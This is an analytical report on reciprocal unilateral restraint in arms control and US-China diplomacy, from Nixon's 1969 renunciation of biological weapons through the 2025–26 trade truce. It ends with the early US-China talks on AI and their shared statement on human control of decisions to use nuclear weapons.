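### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological warfare. After a review lasting more than six months, he confined American research to defensive measures such as immunization and asked the Pentagon how to dispose of its biological weapons. He also backed the principles of a British draft treaty banning them. Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) contains no demand for Soviet action. Nixon hoped to set an example, and said American intelligence would keep watching other countries' programmes.

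Some of this restraint was easy because the review had found that biological weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage, and the country already had a nuclear deterrent. The United States still carried out its promise, destroying its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converting the plants.

Moscow followed publicly. It opposed the British draft at first, but changed its position in 1971 and negotiated the final wording with Washington. The two governments dropped the British provisions for on-site verification and a ban on research. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. But in late 1971, after Moscow had changed its position, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its offensive programme, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, from CISSM, a security studies centre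 at the University of Maryland.

The American example had little effect on the Soviet Union. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, a study for the US National Defense University, Zilinskas (2016) reconstructed the Soviet decision from interviews and memoirs, because the Soviet documents remain secret. By the late 1960s the old programme, which dated from 1928, had stagnated. A faction in the defence ministry thought it useless now that the Soviet Union had so many nuclear weapons, and Nixon's decision may have helped that faction. Its opponents were General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who wanted money for genetic engineering and saw the army as the way to get it.

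Smirnov probably argued that the Americans were lying and had moved the work into companies and universities. In 1970 a US Army journal had printed an article on "ethnic weapons", hypothetical agents that would harm only some populations. In the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have had official approval, so Soviet officers could easily assume that this one did too. Soviet military intelligence also routinely exaggerated American threats. Zilinskas is inferring much of this, but all of it fits what other former officials have said about how the Soviet military chose its weapons.

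The secret programme went on until after the Soviet Union dissolved. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had violated the convention and ordered it to stop. Russian officials later denied that the programme had ever been offensive, and Zilinskas doubts that all of it ended.

This is the worst result in the record, but it does not count only against unilateral steps, because the Soviet Union violated a treaty it had signed. That treaty provided for no more inspection than Nixon's announcement did. It gave the United States legal grounds to complain, but these were useful only after the United States learned of the violation. The United States also kept its defensive research and nuclear forces under Nixon's policy, so the deception harmed it far less than it would have harmed a country that relied on biological weapons.

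### Adelman's argument for doing without agreements

Fifteen years later, Kenneth Adelman, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) from 1983 to 1987 (Reason, *Good Sense, Bad Delivery*, 1990), cited Nixon's renunciation as a success. He argued in the Winter 1984/85 issue of Foreign Affairs (ACDA draft, *Arms Control With and Without Agreements*, 1984) that Washington had come to value signed agreements above their effects. Since the strategic arms talks began in 1969, the number of American missile warheads had doubled and the Soviet number had quadrupled.

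Adelman wanted to supplement treaties with "individual but (where possible) parallel policies". After discussions with Moscow, each government would announce its own restraint as national policy. The two governments would not have to agree on which weapons to count or how to verify them, which is difficult when one side relies on bombers and submarines and the other on large land-based missiles. They could also adjust the arrangement more easily than a treaty. He thought negotiations sometimes did harm, because governments kept obsolete weapons to trade. NATO had decided on its own to withdraw 2,400 nuclear weapons, and he doubted it would have done so if the withdrawal had depended on a treaty.

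He expected American conservatives to fear that only the United States would show restraint, and liberals to suspect a plan to end arms control. He answered the conservatives that a policy which produced harmful one-sided concessions would lose support and stop. He worried more that the policy was too dull to attract public enthusiasm.

Two of Adelman's examples have aged badly. He credited the renunciation of biological weapons with helping to bring about the 1972 convention, but the secret Soviet programme was in full operation when he wrote. He also assumed that verification was mainly an American problem, since Soviet officials could follow American compliance in the press and in Congress. If Zilinskas is right about Smirnov, some of those officials read the American press and concluded that the Americans were cheating. Adelman's other example was the policy of not undercutting the two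 SALT agreements on strategic arms, the second of which the Senate never ratified, as long as Moscow showed equal restraint. He had praised this kind of restraint as easy to adjust, but it was also easy to abandon, and the Reagan administration abandoned it in 1986, citing Soviet violations.

He also distinguished parallel restraint from giving something up first in the hope of improving the atmosphere, a distinction that proved important within a year. No labour union, he wrote, would scrap its strike fund to create a good climate for bargaining. He considered test moratoria particularly futile, because weapons research could not be stopped and newer weapons were often safer.

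### Gorbachev's moratorium

In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, announced a unilateral moratorium on all nuclear explosions, including those underground. It would begin on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and last until the end of the year, or longer if the United States joined.

The Reagan administration did not join the Soviet testing moratorium. American officials pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished a round of tests and could easily pause. They said the United States had to test to keep its warheads reliable and to develop new ones, and could not be sure of detecting small underground explosions. They invited Soviet experts to Nevada to measure an American test, which would have improved verification but not stopped testing.

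Gorbachev extended the halt several times while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. In 1986 he also addressed the objection about detection by allowing American scientists working with a private environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, to install seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Washington kept testing, which suggests that verification had never been its main reason for refusing to stop. At the end of 1986 Moscow announced that it would resume testing after the first American test of the new year. That test took place on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union tested again on 26 February, ending a halt of almost 19 months.

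Gorbachev followed Osgood's advice to persist without an immediate reply, but departed from it by repeating the same step and asking for one specific response. He wanted a halt that would have disrupted programmes the administration valued highly, including research on a nuclear-powered laser for missile defence. The administration might have responded more favourably if the Soviets had invited it to choose some other step, though there is no way to know.

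On 5 October 1991 Gorbachev announced another test halt, for one year. In 1992 Congress passed a nine-month moratorium over the objections of the first Bush administration, and President Clinton later extended it. The Soviet step was nearly the same as in 1985, and detection had improved only somewhat. The main differences were that the Cold War had ended and most members of Congress no longer saw a need for new warheads.

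### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

Gorbachev's second halt was part of a much larger exchange that President George H. W. Bush had opened a week earlier, about a month after a failed coup in Moscow. The exchange mainly covered tactical nuclear weapons, shorter-range arms meant for use on or near a battlefield, which no treaty limited.

| Date | Leader | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| 27 September 1991 | Bush | Bring home and destroy all ground-launched short-range weapons, about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 missile warheads; remove tactical weapons from surface ships and attack submarines; take bombers and 450 older long-range missiles off alert |
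| 5 October 1991 | Gorbachev | Destroy nuclear artillery shells, mines and short-range missile warheads; remove tactical weapons from surface ships and multipurpose submarines; take bombers and 503 long-range missiles off alert; stop testing for a year |
| 28 January 1992 | Bush | Limit the B-2 bomber to 20 aircraft; cancel a small mobile missile; stop making new warheads for submarine missiles |
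| 29 January 1992 | Yeltsin | Confirm Gorbachev's promises; destroy half the warheads for air-defence missiles, half of those for tactical aircraft and a third of those for ships and submarines |

The American and Soviet lists were similar but not identical, and both governments could accept this because neither had to agree that the lists were equal. By May 1992 the Soviet tactical weapons that had been in other republics were back in Russia, and in July Bush announced that the American withdrawals were complete. Bunn calls the initiatives the fastest nuclear reductions ever. By comparison, negotiations on START, the first treaty to cut long-range nuclear forces, lasted from 1982 to 1991, and the treaty did not take effect until December 1994.

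Bidgood counts Bush, like Kennedy, as a practitioner of GRIT. Bush only partly fits, since Osgood wanted governments to start small and Bush started with whole classes of weapons. He could because the United States hardly needed them any more. Its short-range missiles in West Germany were meant for use against Soviet armies in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, and those armies were leaving. Both governments also had a more urgent reason to act, because thousands of small, portable warheads were scattered across a disintegrating Soviet Union. Moscow wanted them under central control at least as much as Washington did.

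The two sides moved quickly, but without verification. They did not exchange figures for their stocks before or after. Outside estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 range from about 12,000 warheads to about 22,000, so even an honest Russian report that a third of some category was gone would have been hard to interpret. Satellites could observe trains and storage sites but could not count the warheads inside.

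In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, a US assistant secretary of state, said that Russia had not entirely kept its commitments, particularly on weapons for its ground forces. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the steps had been gestures of goodwill, not obligations, and that Russia had carried out practically all of them. Neither government could prove its case because there was no shared text or count. Even so, thousands of warheads had left ships, foreign bases and unstable republics, which was useful even if Russia later kept some that it had promised to destroy.

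### The pledge on anti-satellite tests

On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which are launched from the ground or a ship to hit a satellite. The United States had last shot down a satellite in 2008. Fragments from such tests can stay in orbit for years and endanger every country's spacecraft. China's 2007 test produced more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track. A Russian test in November 2021 produced about 1,500 and forced the crew of the International Space Station to shelter in their escape capsules.

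Compliance is easy to check because radars in several countries would detect the debris within hours. Canada was the first ally to join, and by the end of 2023, 37 countries had made the pledge, including every member of the European Union. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make it, by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against, and India, which had destroyed one of its own satellites in 2019, abstained.

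China and Russia both objected that the pledge prohibited only one kind of test and left states free to develop, build, deploy and use the weapon. The United States had already shown it could hit a satellite and kept the missile-defence interceptors that could do it again, so in their view it gave up nothing. Both governments prefer the treaty they have proposed since 2008, which would ban placing weapons in space. The United States rejects that draft because it has no verification provisions and would not cover ground-launched missiles like China's and Russia's.

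China and Russia's failure to match the American pledge was partly obstruction. They had also tested anti-satellite weapons successfully, so by the same reasoning they could have promised to stop without giving up much. But American forces depend on satellites more than Chinese or Russian forces do, and a government that wants an adversary to worry about losing its satellites has some reason not to rule out further tests. The American pledge did make the next test more politically damaging. Its sponsors had hoped that broad support would also bring in China and Russia, but neither had joined when Bunn wrote, more than a year after the announcement.

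### What the statistics show

Famous cases make a poor sample because people remember great successes and great betrayals. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman instead studied the everyday conduct of the United States, the Soviet Union and China. *Three-Way Street* (1990), their book, covers relations among the three since the late 1940s. A companion article, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991), compares three explanations of how great powers behave. Under bureaucratic routine, a government's agencies keep doing what they were already doing. Under reciprocity, a government responds in kind to how it is treated. Under rational expectations, it acts on a forecast of what its rival will do, so only surprises change its conduct.

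They used event data. Coders read news reports, score each public act of one government towards another from very hostile to very friendly, and add up the scores for each period. Three countries give six series, such as American acts towards China and Chinese acts towards the United States. A method called vector autoregression then estimates how much each series depends on its own past and how much on the past of the others.

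A simplified version with two countries shows what the estimates mean. Let x be one government's friendliness this month and y its rival's, and suppose that

x(t) = a·x(t − 1) + b·y(t − 1), with the same rule for y.

Here a measures routine and b measures reciprocity. Suppose a is 0.5 and b is 0.2, both invented values, and the first government makes a single conciliatory gesture worth 1 point. The rival's reply reaches 0.2 in the next month, stays there for another month and then shrinks to about 0.06 by the sixth. The replies eventually total about 0.95 points, nearly as much as the original gesture. But the effect dies away whenever a and b add up to less than 1, and relations return to where they were. A lasting improvement needs further initiatives or some change outside the model.

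Goldstein and Freeman found that the conduct of all three powers was a fairly stable mixture of routine and reciprocity. The connections among the three pairs were complex and uneven, so studying only Washington and Moscow would have missed part of the explanation for their behaviour. In the book, they describe relations as improving in recent decades by "two steps forward, one step back". These results support GRIT's basic assumption that rivals tend to return friendly acts, and also the sceptics' point that much of what governments do has little to do with the other side.

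A later study, *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* (Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2001), applied the method to 12 pairs of states in that region and found reciprocity in nearly every pair with a sustained conflict. But reciprocity did not predict which pairs would come to cooperate more over the long term. The pairs that did had shown either reciprocity or a consistent response to American actions, but so had many pairs that stayed hostile, perhaps because enemies that return friendly acts may also return hostile ones.

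Another weakness of event data for this subject is that coders can score only what newspapers report. They would count the Soviet Union's signing of the Biological Weapons Convention as a friendly act but miss its decision to expand its secret biological weapons programme.

### What separated the answered steps from the others?

The five episodes contain six main steps, because the fissile material cuts of 1964 had their own negotiation and their own reply.

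| Step | Did the two sides talk beforehand? | What would matching it have cost the rival? | Could outsiders see a matching step? | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's test pledge, 1963 | Yes, informally | Little, since it was not testing in the atmosphere | Yes | Held off testing and joined a treaty |
| Fissile material cuts, 1964 | Yes, by letter | Little, since it set its own amount | Hardly | Announced cuts on the same day |
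| Biological weapons, 1969 | No sign of it | A programme with powerful backers | No | Signed a treaty and expanded in secret |
| Soviet test halt, 1985 | No joint preparation | New warheads and missile-defence research | Mostly | Kept testing |
| Tactical weapons, 1991 | Bush telephoned Gorbachev on the day | Little, since it wanted the weapons under firmer control | In part | Announced similar cuts eight days later |
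| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | No joint preparation | Future demonstrations against American satellites | Yes | Voted against the pledge at the UN |

How easily restraint could be checked does not explain when it was answered. Radar could have shown whether China and Russia matched the American pledge of 2022, but they declined to. In 1964 and 1991, governments answered steps that nobody could properly check. An answer is still more believable when it is easy to check. In 1963 Americans could see that the Soviet Union was not testing in the atmosphere, whereas after 1972 they had little more than its signature to rely on.

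The third column fits the outcomes better. In all three answered cases, the rival could match the step by giving up something it did not much want. In all three unanswered cases, matching the step would have ended something that influential people in the rival's government wanted to keep. Congress's response to the second Soviet test halt fits this pattern, because the halt gained support in Washington once Americans had less use for new warheads. Restraint was also more likely to be answered when talks came first, as Bunn and Holloway found across a wider set of cases, but it is hard to say how much the talks contributed, because governments are more willing to talk when they already suspect that they want the same thing. In 1964, at least, the letters themselves helped, since Khrushchev used them to reserve the right to set his own amount and Johnson learned from them what he could safely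 say in public.

Timing probably mattered too. Bunn observes that Kennedy spoke after the Soviet missiles had left Cuba, whereas in 2022 Russia was in the middle of a war in Ukraine. The 1991 initiatives came after the Soviet threat to Western Europe had largely disappeared. Gorbachev's first moratorium, by contrast, began before he and Reagan had met.

Six steps are too few to show how much each of several overlapping explanations mattered. The pattern also raises a problem for Osgood's hope that small exchanges would lead to large ones. Bidgood cites the scholar Nicholas Wheeler's warning that nothing in GRIT ensures that a government that behaves well on minor matters will do so when the stakes and the temptation to cheat are higher. The Soviet Union did not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after 1963, when it had little reason to test there. Eight years later, its leaders approved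 the secret biological weapons programme while their diplomats were negotiating the ban. The programme offered the prospect of a new kind of weapon, and there were no inspectors who might discover it.

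## How have the United States and China used these forms outside AI?

American and Chinese leaders have issued paired statements since February 1972, when Richard Nixon became the first American president to visit China. The two countries had no diplomatic relations then and supported opposite sides in Vietnam. They have since used paired texts or actions to deal with nuclear targeting, carbon emissions, commercial hacking and export controls.

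### One communiqué, two positions

Officials began drafting the 1972 communiqué four months before Nixon's trip. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-13, Documents on China, 1969-1972* shows that the first American draft, of 22 October 1971, had blanks for the dates of the visit and the length of Nixon's talk with Mao Zedong. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, recalled in his memoirs that Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, disliked the draft because it obscured the two sides' differences. Zhou proposed that each government set out its own views. Kissinger came to agree, partly because open disagreement would reassure both countries' allies more than vague statements of agreement would.

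The American Institute in Taiwan publishes the final text, the Shanghai Communiqué, as *Joint Communique of the United States of America and the People's Republic* (1972). One long paragraph opens with "The Chinese side stated" and the next with "The U.S. side stated". China backed a seven-point peace plan from the Vietnamese communists, and the United States backed an eight-point plan of its own. China opposed a revival of Japanese militarism, while the United States said it placed the highest value on its friendship with Japan. After setting out these differences, the two sides listed what they shared, including a promise that neither would seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region.

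The communiqué is a joint text, but its most important passages are parallel declarations. China stated that Taiwan was its province and that American forces had to leave the island. The United States stated that it "acknowledges" that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintain that there is one China, which includes Taiwan, and that it "does not challenge that position". American officials could therefore say that Washington had only noted a Chinese opinion, while Chinese officials could say that Washington had accepted it.

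Translation widened the gap in the 1979 communiqué that established diplomatic relations. The English text again has "acknowledges", but the Chinese text has *chengren*, which can also mean "recognises". The Carter administration told the Senate that it considered the English version binding. A joint text in two languages can therefore work much like two separate statements.

The communiqué also contains a conditional American promise to reduce forces on Taiwan "as the tension in the area diminishes". According to PBS, Nixon and Kissinger had wanted to tie a withdrawal to Chinese help in ending the Vietnam War. The phrase "the area" was vague enough to include Indochina. The last American troops left Taiwan in 1979, and their departure was publicly visible. Both governments still cite the communiqué, probably because it required neither to give up its position. It did not cover American arms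 sales to Taiwan, which the two governments have argued about ever since.

### The 1998 announcement on nuclear targeting

President Bill Clinton and President Jiang Zemin met in Beijing on 27 June 1998. In the White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998), American officials listed joint statements on biological weapons, landmines and South Asia, but wrote that the two presidents had "announced" that their countries would not target strategic nuclear weapons at each other. Clinton was less careful at the press conference, calling it "today's agreement not to target our nuclear missiles at each other", according to the transcript on govinfo (1998). The two descriptions also cover slightly different weapons, because strategic weapons include bombs carried by long-range aircraft as well as missiles.

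The United States had sought the same targeting pledge before Jiang's visit to Washington in 1997. Those talks failed because China also wanted each side to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, officials said in a news report republished by the Federation of American Scientists (1998). In 1998 China settled for the targeting pledge alone. Diamond reports in *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* that Clinton said the American position on first use had not changed. Clinton also called the announcement a helpful counterweight to the recent nuclear tests in South Asia, which may explain why both governments were willing to set aside the question of first use.

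Clinton claimed that the pledge would completely eliminate the prospect of an accidental launch. This was wrong, because changing a missile's target changes where it lands but doesn't stop a technical fault or a confused officer from launching it. According to Diamond, critics objected that nobody could verify the pledge and that either side could retarget its missiles within minutes. Either side could therefore have easily made the pledge without intending to keep it. The pledge has nonetheless lasted, and in January 2022 the United States and China joined Russia, Britain and France in reaffirming that none of their nuclear weapons were targeted at one another.

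The two governments also used a coordinated unilateral pledge on missile exports, another subject of the summit. In 1993 the United States imposed sanctions on China for selling missile components to Pakistan. China promised in October 1994 to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict such exports, and the United States lifted the sanctions. According to Diamond, American officials later acknowledged that China had stopped selling complete missiles and major subsystems but was still selling components and technology, notably to Pakistan and Iran. China had stopped the sales that both governments understood the promise to cover. Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, called the promise a general commitment that did not necessarily cover everything in the regime's technical annex.

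The joint statement on South Asia was stricter. In it, both governments promised to prevent exports that could "in any way assist" Indian or Pakistani nuclear weapons or the ballistic missiles able to deliver them. That wording closed the gap over components only for those two countries, so sales to Iran remained subject to China's looser promise.

### Two climate targets in one announcement

On 12 November 2014, after about nine months of quiet talks, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping issued a joint announcement on climate change in Beijing. The United States said it intended to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below the 2005 level by 2025. China said it intended to have its carbon dioxide emissions peak around 2030 and to get about 20% of its primary energy from non-fossil sources by then.

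In the shared text, each government set a target that suited its own economy, and neither made its target conditional on the other's. Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader in the Senate, complained that the agreement required China to do nothing for 16 years. He overlooked the 20% energy target, which China could hardly reach without years of building wind, solar, hydroelectric and nuclear plants. But he was right that the agreement set no limit on how high Chinese emissions could rise before the peak.

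Outsiders can count power plants more easily than they can measure a country's emissions. In 2015 China's statistics office raised its figures for past coal use, by as much as 17% for 2012. A peak is especially hard to confirm because emissions may dip during a slowdown and then rise again, so nobody can be sure of one for several years.

The United States made less progress toward its target than China did. President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, which the 2014 announcement had helped bring about, and he ordered a second withdrawal in 2025. American emissions in 2024 were only about 20% below the 2005 level, according to the research firm Rhodium Group. China's non-fossil share was close to 20% that year. China would have had an excuse to drop its target if it had made the target conditional on American performance. It kept the target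 mainly because cleaner air and a larger solar industry benefited China regardless of American policy.

### Did the cyber pledge reduce hacking?

In September 2015 Obama and Xi promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, to give its companies a commercial advantage. The White House published the commitment in a fact sheet, and China published a matching one in its own list of results from Xi's visit. The governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations and to hold ministerial talks on cybercrime twice a year.

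The pledge covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", so it did not restrict spying for military or diplomatic purposes. Earlier that year the United States had discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken the personnel records of more than 20 million people from a federal agency. The pledge would have allowed this. It would also have allowed a Chinese agency to steal a fighter aircraft's design for the air force, though perhaps not to pass it on to a company that builds airliners. Investigators who find an intruder in a company's network usually cannot tell how the intruder's employer plans to use the files.

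The best-known count is in *Red Line Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. It covers 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or supported Chinese state interests. Of the break-ins, 182 were in American networks and 80 were in networks in 25 other countries. The number of active break-ins fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. Thirteen of the groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported that attempts to break into American technology and pharmaceutical firms continued in the weeks after the pledge.

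The pledge cannot have started this decline, because FireEye dated the decline's start to mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi spoke. Three other explanations fit parts of the timing.

In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five officers of the People's Liberation Army for hacking American companies. None of them was likely to stand trial, but the indictment showed that the United States could identify individual hackers, and the decline began soon afterwards.

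The timing of the sanctions threat matches the steepest part of the fall. FireEye saw the sharpest drop in the summer of 2015, just before the pledge. In April of that year Obama had created legal powers to impose sanctions, and by late August American newspapers were reporting that his administration was preparing to use them against Chinese companies. China sent Meng Jianzhu, its senior security official, to Washington in September to negotiate.

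The third explanation is Xi's reform of the Chinese military. He was cracking down on corruption and tightening control over its units, and at the end of 2015 he moved its cyber forces into a new organisation. These changes would have given officers who had been stealing secrets for companies on the side good reason to stop. FireEye gave weight to all three explanations.

Chinese attacks on Russia seem to have risen, although military reform alone should have reduced Chinese hacking everywhere. The Russian security company Kaspersky Lab told Bloomberg that it had recorded 194 Chinese attacks on Russian industries in the first seven months of 2016, against 72 in all of 2015. These figures are rough because companies can count only the attacks they detect, but they suggest that American pressure had some effect on which targets China chose.

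The pledge probably helped sustain a decline that other causes had begun. It gave Xi a way to avoid sanctions without admitting past theft, and gave American officials a sentence to quote when they complained. In 2018, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center reported that the volume of Chinese activity was still well below its level before the pledge.

By then other American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said in November 2018 that China had gone well beyond its bounds. In December the Justice Department indicted two hackers, alleging that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security and stolen from more than 45 technology companies. China's foreign ministry denied the charges. The indictment described break-ins, beginning around 2014, at firms that manage other companies' computers,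 so this campaign was under way while FireEye's count of break-ins was falling. A single break-in at such a firm can give hackers access to many clients' networks. The count may therefore have fallen much further than the amount of information stolen, especially if civilian intelligence officers with better methods took over from the army.

### The trade truce of 2025

The most recent case began as an exchange of hostile measures. At the end of September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Affiliates Rule. Companies on the department's Entity List generally need a licence to receive controlled American goods, and the rule extended this requirement to any firm at least 50% owned by listed companies. It was meant to stop companies such as Huawei from buying through subsidiaries. On 9 October, China imposed controls "in reprisal", according to Transport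 Topics' *US Pauses Crackdown on Blacklisted Chinese Firms*. These covered battery materials, rare earths (a group of metals needed for magnets and electronics), and foreign companies' exports of goods containing Chinese rare earths.

On 30 October Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and each side agreed to suspend its new restrictions for a year. Kharon reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States was suspending its rule "in return for" the Chinese suspension. The truce is a mixed case. The strict definition of a reciprocal unilateral measure excludes exchanges agreed beforehand, as this one was, but each government carried out its part as a separate act under its own law.

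| Restriction | Whose? | First suspended until | Now suspended until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | United States | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Rare earth and battery controls of 9 October 2025 | China | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | China | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |
| Measures against Chinese shipping, including port fees | United States | November 2026 | 9 January 2027 |
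| Port fees on ships linked to the United States | China | November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |

There is no sign of a bargain in the legal documents. China suspended six notices of 9 October with a one-sentence document, Announcement No. 70 (2025) of its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which does not mention the United States. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) does not mention China. Under its terms, the Affiliates Rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless American officials acted to extend the truce.

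The condition appears only in the governments' public statements. MOFCOM set out the suspensions in pairs and, for port fees, said China would suspend its measures "once the U.S. suspension takes effect". The governments published no joint text, but the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*, found the two accounts generally consistent.

The two governments' statements differed on some economically important points. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) said that China would issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, which would amount to "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". It also said that China would buy at least 12 million tonnes of soybeans in the last two months of 2025 and 25 million in each of the next three years. MOFCOM promised to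 suspend only the October controls and to "study and refine specific plans". It mentioned agricultural trade but gave no quantities.

China's suspension did not cover the export licensing requirement it had introduced for certain rare earths in April 2025, as JD Supra's *China Suspends Export Controls on Certain Critical Minerals and Related Items* points out. Because of the gap over minerals, an American manufacturer waiting for a licence could believe from the White House account that China was breaking the deal, and a Chinese official could reply that the deal had never covered the April rules. China separately suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, as China Briefing's *US and China Reach Trade Concessions Following Trump-Xi Meeting* (2025) records, but it kept the ban on sales to American military users.

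### How far the truce has held

On 23 September 2026, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent announced that the truce would be extended, keeping the suspensions in place for two months beyond their first year. He said that China was meeting its soybean commitment but falling short on other farm goods, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The soybean commitment specified a figure that customs records could confirm, which may be why his complaint concerned other goods.

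The extensions followed the same method as the original suspensions. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) on file by 5 November. China published its main extensions on 9 November, a day before the truce was due to end. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) lists further matching steps, including American tariff exclusions for 178 categories of Chinese goods. On 24 November China also extended its suspension of the gallium ban, as Global Times reported in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

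American courts also changed the bargain while it was in force by striking down tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. His administration said it would replace them under Section 301, a different trade law. China kept its additional 24% tariff suspended but warned it would adjust its countermeasures in response to US actions, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of 24 pct additional tariff on U.S. goods* (2026). Because China had written its suspension as a national measure, it could respond without reopening an agreement.

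The truce also did not stop either side from creating new restrictions. On 15 November, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States restricted remote use of advanced chips in third countries' data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents this as closing a loophole in existing controls. China could describe its own licensing rules in much the same way. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new chip rules and the unfinished tariff deal as threats to the détente. That deal would cut tariffs on $60 billion of trade, according to gCaptain's *China Extends US Trade Truce by Two Months* (2026). The Shenzhen talks brought no tariff changes, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026).

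A truce that lasts two months at a time depends on whether each side expects another renewal. If p is the probability of renewal, δp replaces δ in the earlier conditions for tit-for-tat, so δp must be at least 1/2 to deter permanent cheating and at least 2/3 to deter a single defection.

Over two months, δ is close to 1, so p itself has to be roughly that high. The figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that frequent talk of a collapse is itself dangerous, because a government that comes to expect a collapse has less reason to hold back.

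### Where vagueness helped and where it did harm

Vague wording served the two governments well in 1972 because neither had to decide soon who was right about Taiwan or whether the other had violated the term "acknowledges". In the cyber pledge, the vague part was the thief's intent, which American officials had to establish every time they wanted to accuse China of a breach. The parts of the trade truce that held best specified dates, percentages or tonnages, while the general licences and the unspecified farm goods led to complaints.

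Precise wording is of little use without a way to check compliance, though. The 1998 pledge was clear enough, but neither government could tell where the other's missiles were aimed. Under the trade truce, by contrast, companies learn within weeks whether a licence has arrived, and they have a financial interest in telling their government when it hasn't. Thousands of companies could therefore monitor the truce without the two governments having to negotiate for it. Hacking is harder to monitor because many victims never discover the theft, and some who do would rather hide it from their shareholders.

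A measure's longevity is also weak evidence of its usefulness. The targeting pledge has lasted more than 28 years, perhaps because it is so easy to keep and nobody can prove a violation. The trade truce has required repeated negotiation and could lapse in January 2027, but it has kept costly restrictions out of force for more than a year.

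## What have the two governments said together about AI?

The United States and China have not published a bilateral joint text on AI. Between May 2024 and early December 2026, their officials met several times and described the results in readouts, fact sheets, press briefings and television interviews. Some of these accounts match almost word for word, while others describe an agreement that only one government has mentioned.

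| Date | Outcome | American account | Chinese account | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First official talks on AI | Readout | Readout | Two separate accounts without a shared commitment |
| November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Readout | Readout | Parallel declarations |
| May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | Remarks by Scott Bessent | Foreign ministry briefing | One side's claim, which the other confirmed |
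| September 2026 | The dialogue again, and a channel for incidents | Fact sheet | List of eight outcomes | Parallel declarations |
| September 2026 | Both sides to use the term "super intelligence" | White House claim | None; the Chinese list has "AI" | One side's claim |
| November 2026 | "Guardrails" and human control of AI | Remarks by Trump | Remarks by Xi, in the Chinese readout | Two statements that do not match |
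| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Television interview with Bessent | None | One side's claim |

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

An account from Fudan University in Shanghai traces the official dialogue to November 2023, when President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco. On 14 May 2024, officials from the two countries met in Geneva for what Camp and Bachman call the first official bilateral dialogue on AI. The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting and issued no joint statement. The Americans reported raising the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese reported objecting to American restrictions on their AI industry. Neither account contains a promise, but both are useful for learning what each delegation wanted people at home to hear.

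Camp and Bachman describe the results of these talks as modest and rank the nuclear statement of November 2024 as the most significant. According to both governments' readouts, Biden and Xi affirmed at their meeting in Lima on 16 November that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both readouts also included a looser line about developing military AI prudently. The Chinese readout put this among Xi's warnings about Taiwan and other "red lines", which the White House had no reason to repeat. But each government attributed the nuclear commitment to both presidents, so it counts as a pair of parallel declarations.

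Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says the statement took more than a year to negotiate. If so, work on it began by about the time of the San Francisco meeting. If MacCarthy and Schonander are right that neither country's policy depended on the promise, a year is a long time to spend on it. But Sullivan has some interest in making the result look hard-won.

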